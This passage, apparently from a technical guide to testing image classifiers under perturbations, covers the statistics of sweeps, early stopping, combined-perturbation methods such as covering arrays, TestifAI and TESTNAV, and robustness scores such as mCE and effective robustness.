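The estimates above assume independent images. Fifty photographs of the same pump housing, or fifty frames of one video, resemble each other, so the model will often get most of them right or most of them wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation within each group. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error. At a ratio of 3, 1,000 photographs would be as informative as about 110 independent ones.

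A perturbation sweep also creates groups of related predictions, because each original image appears at every level. The seven levels of the rotation example produce 7,000 predictions from 1,000 photographs. To find the standard error of the average accuracy over the sweep, the tester should first average the seven results for each photograph and then use those 1,000 averages in the calculation. Entering N = 7,000 in the formula would give a margin that is too small. Adding levels shows more of the curve but isn't a substitute for testing more photographs.

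### Why every level should use the same images

Using the same photographs at every level makes the differences in accuracy between levels more precise. An unusually hard photograph tends to be hard at both 0 and 10 degrees, so it lowers both accuracies and largely cancels out of the difference. With separate photographs at each level, one level could get more hard ones by chance.

Let f be the share of images that change from correct to wrong between two levels, and g the share that change from wrong to correct. The standard error of the accuracy difference is then

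SE = √((f + g − (f − g)²)/N)

In the invented rotation sweep, the classifier labeled 800 of 1,000 images correctly at 0 degrees and 780 of the same images correctly at 10 degrees. Suppose 35 images changed from correct to incorrect and 15 changed from incorrect to correct. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7 points and a 95% margin of 1.4, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points. With 1,000 different images at each level, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the interval would run from −1.6 to 5.6, which includes zero. Matching the precision of the 1,000 shared images would take about 6,700 separate images per level.

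Sharing images helps less as the perturbation gets stronger and more answers change. Between 0 and 30 degrees, where 230 answers became wrong and 30 became right, it reduces the standard error only from 2.0 to 1.5 points. Comparing models on the same test items reduces the standard error in the same way, so Miller and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend it for language models.

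Reusing random values can help in a similar way. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of an economic simulation, compared two conditions using either the same seeds or independent ones. If results vary equally in both conditions, sharing the seeds multiplies the standard error of the difference between them by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results that share a seed. For Gaussian noise, a tester can draw one noise pattern per photograph and multiply it by each level's standard deviation. This will probably help less than sharing photographs across levels, but it requires no extra computing. Each photograph should still have its own pattern, or one unusual pattern could affect the whole sweep.

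### Dividing a fixed budget between images and levels

A tester who can run B predictions for one perturbation has to choose the number of images, N, and the number of levels, K, so that N × K = B. More levels leave smaller gaps in the curve, and more images make each point more precise. The method below is worst-case reasoning worked out for this reference from the Lh/2 bound on unmeasured changes and the sampling margin above, not an established rule.

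If K levels are spread evenly over a range R, the step size h is R/K and the bound becomes LR/(2K). Since N = B/K, the sampling margin is z√(p(1 − p)K/B), with z = 1.96 for 95%. The total to minimise is

E(K) = LR/(2K) + z√(p(1 − p)K/B)

The first term falls as K grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

LR/(2K²) = z√(p(1 − p)/B) / (2√K)

and therefore

K^(3/2) = LR√B / (z√(p(1 − p)))

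Suppose accuracy changes by at most 5 points per degree (L = 0.05), the range covers 30 degrees, the budget is 20,000 predictions, and accuracy is about 80%. The numerator is 0.05 × 30 × 141.4 = 212.1 and the denominator is 1.96 × 0.4 = 0.784, so K^(3/2) is about 271 and K is about 42. The budget then allows about 480 images per level.

| Levels | Images per level | Largest gap error | Sampling margin | Total |
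|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 7.5 points | 1.8 points | 9.3 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 3.8 points | 2.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 42 | 476 | 1.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 80 | 250 | 0.9 points | 5.0 points | 5.9 points |

The total error changes little around the optimum, so 30 to 60 levels would be reasonable here. At the optimum, the sampling margin is always twice the gap error, so a tester can quickly check an existing design by comparing the two. If the gap error is larger, the sweep needs more levels. If the tester can run eight times as many predictions, the best split is twice as many levels and four times as many images, which would halve the total error.

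The assumptions mostly overestimate the number of levels needed. For example, a slope of 5 points per degree can't continue over the whole 30 degrees. With L at 1.5 points per degree, as assumed earlier for the rotation example, the best split is about 19 levels of 1,050 images each. Concentrating levels where the curve is steep, or joining the points with lines when accuracy only falls, reduces the number further. The total also adds a guaranteed limit to a statistical margin, so it is a cautious planning figure, not a 95% interval.

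The reasoning also relies on the assumptions that the images are independent, p is the same across the whole range, and each level is in the middle of one of K equal intervals. If the first and last levels are at the ends of the range instead, the step is R/(K − 1), which makes little difference for 42 levels. The sampling margin applies to the accuracy at each level. If the tester uses the same images at every level, the differences between levels are more precise than the table suggests, so a few more levels may be worthwhile when the main aim is to find where accuracy falls.

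Sometimes the number of labelled photographs limits a sweep more than the computing budget does. A team with only 300 photographs and a budget of 20,000 predictions could run 67 levels instead of 20, but this would mainly show in more detail how the classifier performs on those 300 photographs. It wouldn't reduce the sampling margin.

### Subsampling in recent studies

Recent studies with many models often test on a sample of the available images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which compares ways of adapting pretrained networks for robustness, tested 1,440 combinations of dataset, network and training method. To limit computation, it used test sets of at most 1,000 images (420 for the satellite dataset), drawn by stratified sampling to preserve the class proportions.

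For common perturbations such as blur and snow, the test code cycled through the perturbations, applying one to each image, so each of the 11 types got about 90 of the 1,000 images. At 80% accuracy, the average over all types still has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, but a figure for snow alone would have a margin of about 8 points. This design suits a study that needs one robustness score per network, but not a sweep, because each perturbation is applied to different photographs and there are too few of them for a response curve.

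Zimmerli and colleagues drew 100,000 images at each of ImageNet-C's five severities, spread over 19 perturbations. Testing every image would have taken 950,000 predictions per severity, so sampling cut the number by almost 90%. At 80% accuracy, treating the images as independent gives a margin of error of 0.25 points for the average at one severity and about 1.1 points for a single perturbation. The real margins are probably somewhat larger, because ImageNet-C has only 50,000 original photographs and each appears about twice in the sample. The larger margins hardly affect their conclusions. At severity 5, for instance, the estimated share of originally correct predictions that became wrong ranged from 29.6% to 51.6% across four versions of one network design.

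A tester who uses a sample of the photographs should draw it once, save the list and use the same photographs for every model and level. Drawing a new sample for each model would lose the benefit of comparing models on the same photographs.

### Stopping early

Running the images in batches and stopping when the accuracy at a level seems settled can also reduce the number of predictions. Arif and colleagues built such a rule into TestifAI, their tool for predicting how a model performs under combined perturbations. The rule uses batches of 100 images, a threshold of 0.005 and a window of 3, and they report that these settings gave a good, unbiased estimate in their experiments.

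The published algorithm compares the accuracies of single batches, not running averages over all the images tested. Accuracy on a batch of 100 images changes in steps of 0.01, so the accuracies of two batches differ by less than 0.005 only if both have the same number of correct answers. With a window of 3, the algorithm checks three successive differences, so four batches in a row must have the same number of correct answers.

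Such a tie is mostly luck. If the model's accuracy is 80%, the chance that four given batches tie is about 1 in 2,000. A test set of 10,000 images contains 97 runs of four successive batches, so the rule would stop early in fewer than 5% of tests at that accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the chance is about 1 in 26, and the rule usually stops before the end. The rule therefore saves predictions mainly at levels where the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Those levels need fewer images because p(1 − p) is small, but the rule includes no check that the estimate is precise enough.

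At 80% accuracy, a running-average rule with the same threshold and window would typically stop after about ten batches, or 1,000 images. The reported savings fit the single-batch version better. For CIFAR-10, Arif and colleagues needed about 900,000 predictions without early stopping and 845,000 with it, whereas a running-average rule would have cut the total to roughly 100,000. Early stopping reduced predictions more for handwritten digits (from 900,000 to 600,000) and traffic signs (from 1.1 million to 458,000), where clean accuracy is higher.

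Switching to running averages wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an average can be stable without being precise. The tenth batch contributes only a tenth of the average, so even an unusual batch moves it little. After 1,000 images, the average may change by less than half a point per batch and still have a margin of error of 2.5 points.

It is better to stop when the margin of error is small enough. For a target of 2 percentage points, the tester calculates 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) after each batch, where p is the accuracy so far and n is the number of images so far, and stops when the result falls below 0.02. That takes about 2,400 images at 50% accuracy, 1,540 at 80% and 190 at 98%. The tester should also set a minimum of a few hundred images, because a first batch that happens to have no errors would give a margin of zero and end the test too early. The tester should shuffle the images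 beforehand, since a dataset sorted by class could fill the first batches with a single class, and use the same order at every level. Levels that stop at different points still share their first images, so the tester can compare them on those.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look good makes a wrong conclusion more likely. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is exactly 60% and the tester checks after each of ten batches whether it differs significantly from 60%. Each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is about 19%. A tester who wants to stop as soon as the classifier passes or fails needs a sequential test, which sets stricter limits for each check. Otherwise, the tester should fix the number of images in advance.

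## How can combined perturbations be tested without running every combination?

A camera can be out of focus, tilted and in dim light at the same time, and a classifier that handles each problem alone may fail when they occur together. Separate sweeps can't detect this. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations is the product of the number of levels for each perturbation.

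### How quickly the number grows

A configuration assigns one level to each perturbation. Three perturbations with six levels each, counting "no change" as level 0, have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 configurations. One leaves the image unchanged, 15 have a single active perturbation, 75 have two and 125 have all three. A fourth perturbation with six levels raises the total to 1,296. Testing 10,000 images in each configuration would then require about 13 million predictions.

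The total is even larger if the order of the perturbations matters. Each pair then has two possible orders and each triple has six, so three perturbations require 1 + 15 + 2 × 75 + 6 × 125 = 916 tests.

The order in which perturbations are applied can change the result. If a script applies a horizontal motion blur and then rotates the image by 30 degrees, the streaks tilt with the object, but they stay horizontal if it rotates first. Gaussian blur spreads equally in all directions, so the object looks nearly the same in either order. However, the black corners created by the rotation smear into the picture if the blur comes second and keep sharp edges if it comes first. Order has a larger effect with noise. A Gaussian blur of σ = 2 reduces existing noise from a standard deviation of 30 grey levels to about 4, but noise added after the blur keeps its full strength.

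Some researchers test pairs of perturbations in both orders. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2022) treats salt-and-pepper noise followed by rotation as a different test from rotation followed by noise. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) includes all 30 ordered pairs of six perturbations, among them Gaussian blur and a 90-degree rotation. It also includes 130 sequences sampled from the 1,920 possible sequences of three to six perturbations.

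A tester with a specific camera can usually avoid this extra work, because the camera fixes the order in which the perturbations occur. The object turns before the lens blurs it, the sensor adds noise after the lens, and compression comes last. On the pump-housing line, the script should rotate the housing first and then blur the image in the direction of the belt.

### The independence shortcut

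If perturbations act independently, the tester can multiply the accuracies from single sweeps instead of running combinations. In an example from Arif and colleagues, accuracy is 0.9 under one perturbation, 0.8 under a second and 0.7 under a third. The predicted accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the first two together and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three.

Multiplying the accuracies under each perturbation to estimate their combined effect works only if clean accuracy is close to 100%. For a classifier with a clean accuracy of 80%, three perturbations that change nothing would give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, although the true figure is 80%. Multiplying the ratios of perturbed to clean accuracy, and then multiplying the result by clean accuracy, corrects this.

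Even the corrected product can be too high or too low. Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 clean images right but fails on 100 of them when they are blurred and on 200 when they are darkened. If these failures were independent, it would get 720 right with both perturbations applied. Assuming that adding a second perturbation never corrects a failure, it could get as many as 800 right if the 100 blur failures are all among the 200 darkening failures, but at most 700 if the two groups don't overlap. A result below 700 means that the classifier gets some images right under each perturbation alone but wrong under both together.

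Measured pairs show whether the shortcut is safe. The tester runs all 75 pairs, compares each accuracy with its prediction and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (measured − predicted)² / (predicted · (1 − predicted) / N)

N is the number of images per configuration. If the perturbations act independently, each pair adds about 1 to the total on average, and for 75 pairs the total would exceed about 96 by chance only 5% of the time. A pair with a predicted accuracy of 72% and a measured accuracy of 68% on 1,000 images adds 7.9.

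The cut-off is approximate, because the pairs share the same photographs and the predictions come from measured accuracies, which have their own errors. The test also becomes very strict with many images. With 10,000, a difference of one percentage point adds 5 to the total, so the tester should look at the size of the differences as well as the total. If every pair passes, Arif and colleagues consider it likely that triples are independent too, which would save running the 125 triples. This assumption is reasonable, but independent pairs don't guarantee independent triples, so it is worth measuring a few.

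### Covering every pair with a few tests

A covering array is a short list of configurations in which every pair of levels, for every two perturbations, occurs at least once. Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the standard illustration: four parameters with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine tests can cover all the pairs. One such list, with 0 for no change, 1 for mild and 2 for strong, looks like this:

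| Test | Blur | Darkening | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For example, test 7 combines strong blur with strong rotation, and test 8 combines strong blur with strong noise. The list needs at least as many tests as there are level pairs for two perturbations, which is 9 here and 36 with six levels each. Three six-level perturbations need exactly 36 tests, compared with 216 for every combination.

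The guarantee covers only pairs. For any three of the perturbations in the table, the nine tests include nine of the 27 possible triples, so a failure that needs one particular triple has a two-in-three chance of going unnoticed. The results are also hard to interpret, because low accuracy in test 8, for example, could be caused by the strong blur, the strong noise, the mild darkening or any combination of them. The plain average over the nine tests also isn't a good estimate of average accuracy in use.

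Chandrasekaran and colleagues applied the method to three networks that predict a car's steering angle from camera images, using seven image transformations with ten values each. For each of 19 starting images, they first discarded every value that alone changed any network's steering by more than 2.5 degrees. They then combined the remaining values into pairwise tests, typically about 121 per image. For one image, 29 of the 121 tests changed one network's steering by more than 2.5 degrees, and 95 did so for another network. Each value in those tests had stayed within the limit on its own, so the larger changes came from combining them. Some combinations may also have changed the correct steering angle, in which case the network's change was not an error.

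They tried several orders of the transformations and reported that the order had "minimal impact" on the predictions. They didn't test added noise or motion blur, so this finding may not apply to the cases where order has the most obvious effect.

Pairwise testing comes from conventional software, where a small number of interacting factors typically causes each fault, but a classifier's accuracy can fall gradually as the total damage to the image increases. Evidence that pairwise lists find more errors than other short lists is mixed. In *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues found that pairwise images activated more of the networks' neurons than images from DeepTest, an established tool. But activating more neurons doesn't necessarily reveal more errors, and the study didn't compare pairwise testing with random testing.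 A page by NIST, the US standards institute, quotes a 2023 comparison on driving systems by Klück and colleagues, in which tests that covered combinations of three factors found every type of fault, while search-based and random testing did not always do so.

Wan and Wang (2026) report a less favourable result in *M³-Test*, which tested models that answer questions about images. They combined five image perturbations with five kinds of change to the question's wording, such as typing errors, at four strengths each. They ran all 400 combinations, so they knew which failures a shorter list of combinations would miss. The table shows two models' results for questions that the models answered correctly in the clean test and all 40 single tests.

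| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed the clean and single tests | 540 | 658 |
| Share of these that failed at least one combination | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Affected questions found by 25 random tests | 43% | 44% |
| Found by 25 pairwise tests | 53% | 57% |
| Found by testing the strongest combinations first | 65% | 68% |
| Found by an order learned from other models | 80% | 80% |

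Covering every pair was better than random choice but worse than starting with the strongest combinations. Testing only the strongest combinations would still miss failures, since 14.1% and 11.4% of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed at a weaker one. This may be because the strongest version was not simply a more damaged copy of the weaker one. For instance, the brightness change could darken the image at one level and brighten it at another. A sweep in one direction should have less of this problem. The percentages don't transfer to image classifiers because these models were also given altered questions.

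Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests on these questions failed, so average accuracy would hardly have shown the problem.

### Predicting the combinations that were not run

TestifAI estimates accuracy under combinations that the tester never runs. It runs the clean test, all single perturbations and all pairs, which makes 91 of the 216 configurations for three perturbations. It records whether the classifier was right or wrong on each image and uses these outcomes to train a second, much smaller model that predicts the 125 triples. (The paper also gives this number as 126, but five active levels for each of three perturbations make 125.)

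The second model is a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts configurations into groups using yes-or-no questions about their severities, such as "is the blur above 2?". It predicts a configuration's accuracy as the share of correct answers among the training results in the same group, and the forest averages the predictions of all the trees. The forest receives only the severities, not the images.

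Arif and colleagues tested this on five tasks and ran every configuration to check the predictions. The savings below are relative to running all 216 configurations on every test item, and they include the effect of TestifAI's early-stopping rule at each configuration.

| Task | Perturbations | Clean accuracy | Predictions saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | brightness, zoom, motion blur | 98.4% | 73% |
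| CIFAR-10 photographs | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 94.7% | 62% |
| Objects in driving scenes | shift, scale, contrast | 82.2% | 73% |
| Traffic signs | darkening, video coding errors, Gaussian blur | 97.6% | 83% |
| Pairs of questions (text) | synonyms, typing errors, contractions | 91.2% | 58% |

The paper summarises the saving as 60 to 80%. Skipping the triples accounts for 58% in every task, and early stopping for the rest.

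It also reports an aggregate error below 7%. This is the error in average accuracy over a group of configurations, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The largest error, 0.109 (about 11 percentage points), was in the region where all three perturbations had a severity of 3 or higher. All 27 configurations there are triples, so the forest had no direct measurements of them. The 7% figure therefore can't be a limit for every region.

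The forest's error was within 10 percentage points for over 90% of the 216 individual configurations. That total includes the 91 used for training, whose results the forest should reproduce almost exactly. Up to 21 of the 216 could have larger errors, and if all 21 were triples, they would make up 17% of the triples. For the photographs and the text task, every error was within 5 points. Arif and colleagues also chose the forest's settings by checking them against some measured triples, which a tester who skips the triples wouldn't have.

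A random forest predicts averages of the accuracies in its training data, so it can't predict a value below the lowest of them. If the worst pair of perturbations leaves an accuracy of 40%, the forest can't predict 25% for a triple. Accuracies in the five tasks shifted downwards as more perturbations were combined, so we expect the forest to overestimate accuracy for the most severe triples. The paper defines error as predicted minus true accuracy but describes positive errors as underestimates, so the direction of the forest's errors is unclear.

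A simple formula provides a second estimate without this floor:

r(ABC) ≈ r(AB) · r(AC) · r(BC) · r(clean) / (r(A) · r(B) · r(C))

Here r is the accuracy under the perturbations in brackets. The formula assumes that three perturbations have no joint effect beyond their pairwise effects. With a clean accuracy of 100%, single accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and pair accuracies of 66%, 60% and 52%, it gives about 41%, which is below the worst pair. If the forest and the formula disagree widely, the tester should run that triple. Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of measured triples improved the predictions when they combined four perturbations.

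### Using fewer images instead

For a fast classifier, it may be better to run every configuration on fewer images. Running all 216 configurations on the same 1,000 photographs takes 216,000 predictions and gives each accuracy estimate a 95% margin of error of at most 3.1 percentage points. TestifAI used almost four times as many predictions on CIFAR-10, even with early stopping, and its errors for single configurations were as large as 5 points.

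A tester who needs only the overall average accuracy can give each photograph one randomly chosen configuration. With 10,000 photographs, this takes 10,000 predictions, and the estimate has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. To match real use, the script can draw common conditions more often than rare ones.

Prediction is more useful when each run is slow or when there are many perturbations. With four perturbations, 171 of the 1,296 configurations are clean, single or paired. With five, as planned for the pump-housing line, 276 of the 7,776 are. A tester can save more time by running only the singles and pairs on a sample of photographs.

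### Searching for the worst plausible cases

Averages can hide the few combinations that do the most harm. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, search for configurations that lower accuracy as much as possible while keeping the images close to the originals. These aims conflict, since heavier damage usually causes more errors, so there is rarely a single best answer. The search instead looks for the Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats. One configuration beats another if it is at least as good on both aims and better on at least one. In this invented example, similarity runs from 0 to 1:

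| Configuration | Accuracy lost | Similarity to originals |
|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | 8 points | 0.90 |
| Mild blur and darkening | 24 points | 0.75 |
| Strong noise | 20 points | 0.60 |
| Strong blur and noise | 45 points | 0.35 |

Strong noise is not on the Pareto front, because mild blur with darkening reduces accuracy more and changes the images less. The other three are on it.

TESTNAV uses an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II. It starts with 110 random configurations and measures the accuracy loss and similarity of each. It then mixes and slightly changes their severities to create new configurations, keeps the best 110 from the old and new ones, and repeats. To choose between equally ranked configurations, it keeps those whose scores differ most from the rest, so that the search doesn't concentrate on one part of the front.

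The researchers tested TESTNAV on image classification, a language task and two code-writing tasks, each with four perturbations at six levels. They ran all 1,296 configurations for each task beforehand to find the true front. TESTNAV found the complete front up to 2.15 times faster than the competing searches that also found all of it, but it still had to run 35.8% to 89.3% of the configurations, or roughly 460 to 1,160. Running configurations in random order would take about 1,250 runs on average to find all 27 configurations in the image task's front.

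Finding part of the front is easier, and simpler methods are sometimes better at it. The researchers measured how early each search found the front's members, using two similarity measures per task. For images, TESTNAV scored highest on both measures, at about 0.70 compared with 0.51 for random search. A simpler search scored highest in five of the six comparisons on language and code. The image result comes from one network and one dataset, and the researchers had tuned TESTNAV's settings on the same four tasks. A tester may therefore see a smaller advantage elsewhere.

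The front also depends on how the tester measures similarity. One measure, SSIM, compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of each image with its original. Another, KID, uses features from a neural network to compare the whole set of perturbed images with the clean set. Both gave a front of 27 configurations for the image task, but 14 of these had three active perturbations under KID, compared with four under SSIM. Neither measure shows whether a person could still recognise the object. In the TestifAI paper's examples, some images were identifiable and others with the same KID score weren't. The tester should therefore look at the images produced by the configurations on the front before treating those configurations as real weaknesses.

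### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions, so the number of configurations is only part of the comparison. The figures below are for four perturbations with six levels each.

| Question | Method | Configurations run |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the classifier on average, overall or in one region? | Measured singles and pairs with predictions for the rest (TestifAI) | 171 |
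| Has the classifier faced every pair of levels at least once? | Covering array | slightly more than 36 |
| Which combinations do the most harm to images that still resemble the originals? | Evolutionary search (TESTNAV) | about 460 to 1,160 for the full front |

A covering array is a sensible first check because it needs few test runs, but a good result is weak evidence that no harmful combination exists. TestifAI suits a team that wants to ask about many regions of the test space without running each one. TESTNAV suits a team looking for failures to fix, which can stop once it has enough examples.

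All of these methods use the levels chosen for the single sweeps. If the first two blur levels barely change the images, two of the six blur settings in the combined test are nearly identical to no blur. If the classifier fails only between two levels, none of the methods will find the failure.

The single sweeps can also help reduce the number of levels. For the pump housings, the team could keep three levels per perturbation: no change, the point where accuracy starts to fall, and the strongest value expected on the line. Five perturbations then have 243 configurations instead of 7,776. With 1,000 photographs, that is 243,000 predictions, or about four minutes on a processor that classifies 1,000 images per second, so the team could run every configuration.

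## Do sweep scores rank models fairly and predict errors on real images?

A full ImageNet-C sweep produces 75 accuracy figures per model. Researchers usually combine such figures into one score to compare models, and the method they choose can change which model ranks first. The model with the best score may not make the fewest errors on real images.

### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich score ImageNet-C with the mean corruption error, or mCE. It uses error rates, which are one minus accuracy. For each perturbation c, the tester adds up the model's errors over the five severities s and divides the total by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

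CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mCE is the average of the 15 results, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than extra brightness does.

A model can lower its mCE simply by becoming more accurate on all images, clean ones included. The relative version therefore subtracts the clean error at every severity:

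Relative CE(c) = Σ (E(s, c) − E_clean) / Σ (E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean)

Suppose one model's error rises from 20% on clean images to 50% on perturbed ones, and another's rises from 40% to 60%. The first has the better mCE because it makes fewer errors on perturbed images, but the second has the better relative score because its error rises by 20 points instead of 30. Like the accuracy ratio, the relative score can favor a model that already performed poorly on clean images.

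From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE did not improve. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on perturbed images mainly because it made fewer errors overall.

A single mCE can also hide large differences between perturbations. These are Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for two networks:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Fog | Brightness | Pixelation |
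|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 75 | 68 | 102 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 78 | 69 | 80 |

ResNet-18 has the better mCE, and about a third of its lead comes from pixelation. VGG-19 would be slightly better on these figures for a camera that is often used in fog and never pixelates its images.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the perturbations unequal weights. In this invented example with two perturbations, the plain average and the adjusted one put the models in opposite orders:

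| Model | Error under noise | Error under brightness | Plain average | Average after dividing by AlexNet's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90% | 50% | 70% | 100 |
| P | 60% | 40% | 50% | 73 |
| Q | 68% | 34% | 51% | 72 |

AlexNet makes fewer errors under brightness changes than under noise, so each point of error under brightness counts 1.8 times as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, which would give the plain average. Any baseline puts the scores on a common scale, but the choice can change the ranking. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a study of a training method, reports both the plain and the AlexNet-adjusted averages, so readers can check whether the ranking depends on AlexNet.

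The same paper notes that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C. These pipelines may differ in compression, for example. The downloadable images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a team that generates the perturbed images in memory without compressing them tests on slightly different images. Small differences between published scores may therefore come from the pipelines rather than the models.

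### How the levels weight the average

The choice of levels can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models have these accuracies at three blur widths:

| Model | 2 pixels | 4 pixels | 6 pixels | Average of the first two | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 50% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| B | 88% | 80% | 70% | 84.0% | 79.3% |

Model A has the higher average score if the sweep stops at a blur of 4 pixels, and model B does if it continues to 6. Both averages are correct, but a 6-pixel blur has no weight in the first and a third of the weight in the second. The tester set these weights by choosing the range.

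Spacing has the same effect. A leads whenever the strongest level has less than about 15% of the weight and the two milder levels split the rest equally. A sweep with seven evenly spaced levels from 2 to 4 pixels and one at 6 would put A ahead by about half a point, if accuracy changes linearly between 2 and 4 pixels.

A tester who knows how often each strength occurs can set the weights directly. If 50% of a camera's images have a blur of about 2 pixels, 40% have 4 and 10% have 6, A scores 84% and B scores 83%. If the shares for another camera are 40%, 40% and 20%, A scores 80% and B scores 81.2%, so A is the better choice for the first camera and B for the second. The benchmark's equal weights are a convention for when these shares are unknown.

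### Other ways to summarise a response curve

The area under the response curve is less sensitive to spacing, as the blur pilot showed, but it still depends on the range. Suppose model A has a clean accuracy of 92% and model B has 90%. Up to 4 pixels, the average height of the curve is higher for A (89.3%) than for B (86.5%), but up to 6 pixels it is slightly higher for B (82.7%) than for A (82.0%).

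If the application requires a minimum accuracy, the tester can report the blur width at which each model falls below it. With linear interpolation between levels, A falls below 80% at about 4.3 pixels and B at 4.0. If the minimum is 75%, the widths are 4.6 and 5.0, and the order reverses. The tester should therefore take the minimum from the application and fix it before seeing the curves. As with bisection, the result can mislead if accuracy crosses the minimum more than once.

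A stricter summary is the worst-case accuracy from the rotation example, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly at every level. From the totals in the table, we can tell only that it is between 25% and 50% for A and between 38% and 70% for B. Adding levels can lower this share but never raise it, so two models are comparable only if they are tested on the same levels.

| Summary | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
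|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted 50/40/10 | What share of this camera's images will the classifier get right? | 84% | 83% |
| Area under the curve, 0 to 6 pixels | How accurate is it if every blur width in the range is equally likely? | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| Blur at which accuracy falls below 80% | How far can the focus drift before the classifier misses its requirement? | 4.3 pixels | 4.0 pixels |
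| Correct at all three widths | How many objects can it recognise whatever the blur? | 25% to 50% | 38% to 70% |

The strict count suits a system that sees the same object under changing conditions and must never misclassify it, such as a robot that approaches a part while its camera refocuses. It is too harsh for a system that photographs each part once.

### Models with the same score can behave differently

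Models that tie on the strict count can still respond differently to the levels. In *ML4ML*, Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021) trained 600 small networks and studied how they responded to rotation, brightness and scaling. For rotation, they used 31 angles, from −15 to 15 degrees in 1-degree steps. They selected twelve networks whose robust accuracy, the strict count over all the angles, was within 1.5 points of 66.5%.

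They then compared every pair of angles. For angles i and j, one of their measures is

δ(i, j) = √(average over images of [conf_i(x) − conf_j(x)]²)

where conf_i(x) is the network's highest confidence score for image x at angle i. Plotting the results as colours gives a grid of 31 by 31 squares. For a well-behaved network, the difference is zero on the diagonal, where i equals j, and grows smoothly as the angles move apart. Some grids looked quite different. One type of irregularity showed that a network reacted differently to positive and negative changes. Another was a sharp line at a single setting, which could mean that the network can't handle that setting or that this particular transformation had an unusual effect on the images.

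The researchers also made grids from the signals inside each network and asked three machine-learning professionals to judge them. By majority vote, the judges rated five of the twelve networks invariant to rotation and the other seven not, although the networks' scores were nearly equal. The judges agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

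Liao and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict the judges' verdicts from features of the grids. For rotation on CIFAR-10, it agreed with the judges 91% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple cut-off on robust accuracy. This comparison favours the grids, because the judges had based their verdicts on the same grids. The study doesn't show that the networks the judges rejected would make more errors in use.

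Liao and Chen's *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* describes a later experiment that replaced the backgrounds of photographs instead of rotating the whole image. It shows four networks with the same accuracy and the same worst-case accuracy. The judges failed two, called one borderline and passed one. One of the failed networks was highly confident in its wrong answers, which would matter to any system that uses confidence to decide when to ask a person. Agreement between the judges was about 0.65, lower than for rotation.

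A tester can make the confidence grid without running the model again if the sweep stored a confidence for every image and level. Plotting two models' response curves on the same axes is simpler and would already show the difference between models A and B.

### Do the scores predict accuracy on new photographs?

The scores discussed so far come from altered copies of existing photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examines whether models that do well on such copies also do well on new, unaltered images. The team tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The conditions included 38 types of synthetic perturbation and seven natural shifts, which are sets of unaltered photographs or video frames collected or selected differently from ImageNet's images.

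Clean accuracy complicates the comparison because models that are better on ImageNet are usually better on other photographs too. For 78 ordinary models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00 to two decimals. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the model's clean accuracy

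Suppose ordinary models with 76% clean accuracy typically get 64% on the new images. A model with the same clean accuracy but 65% on the new images has an effective robustness of 1 point.

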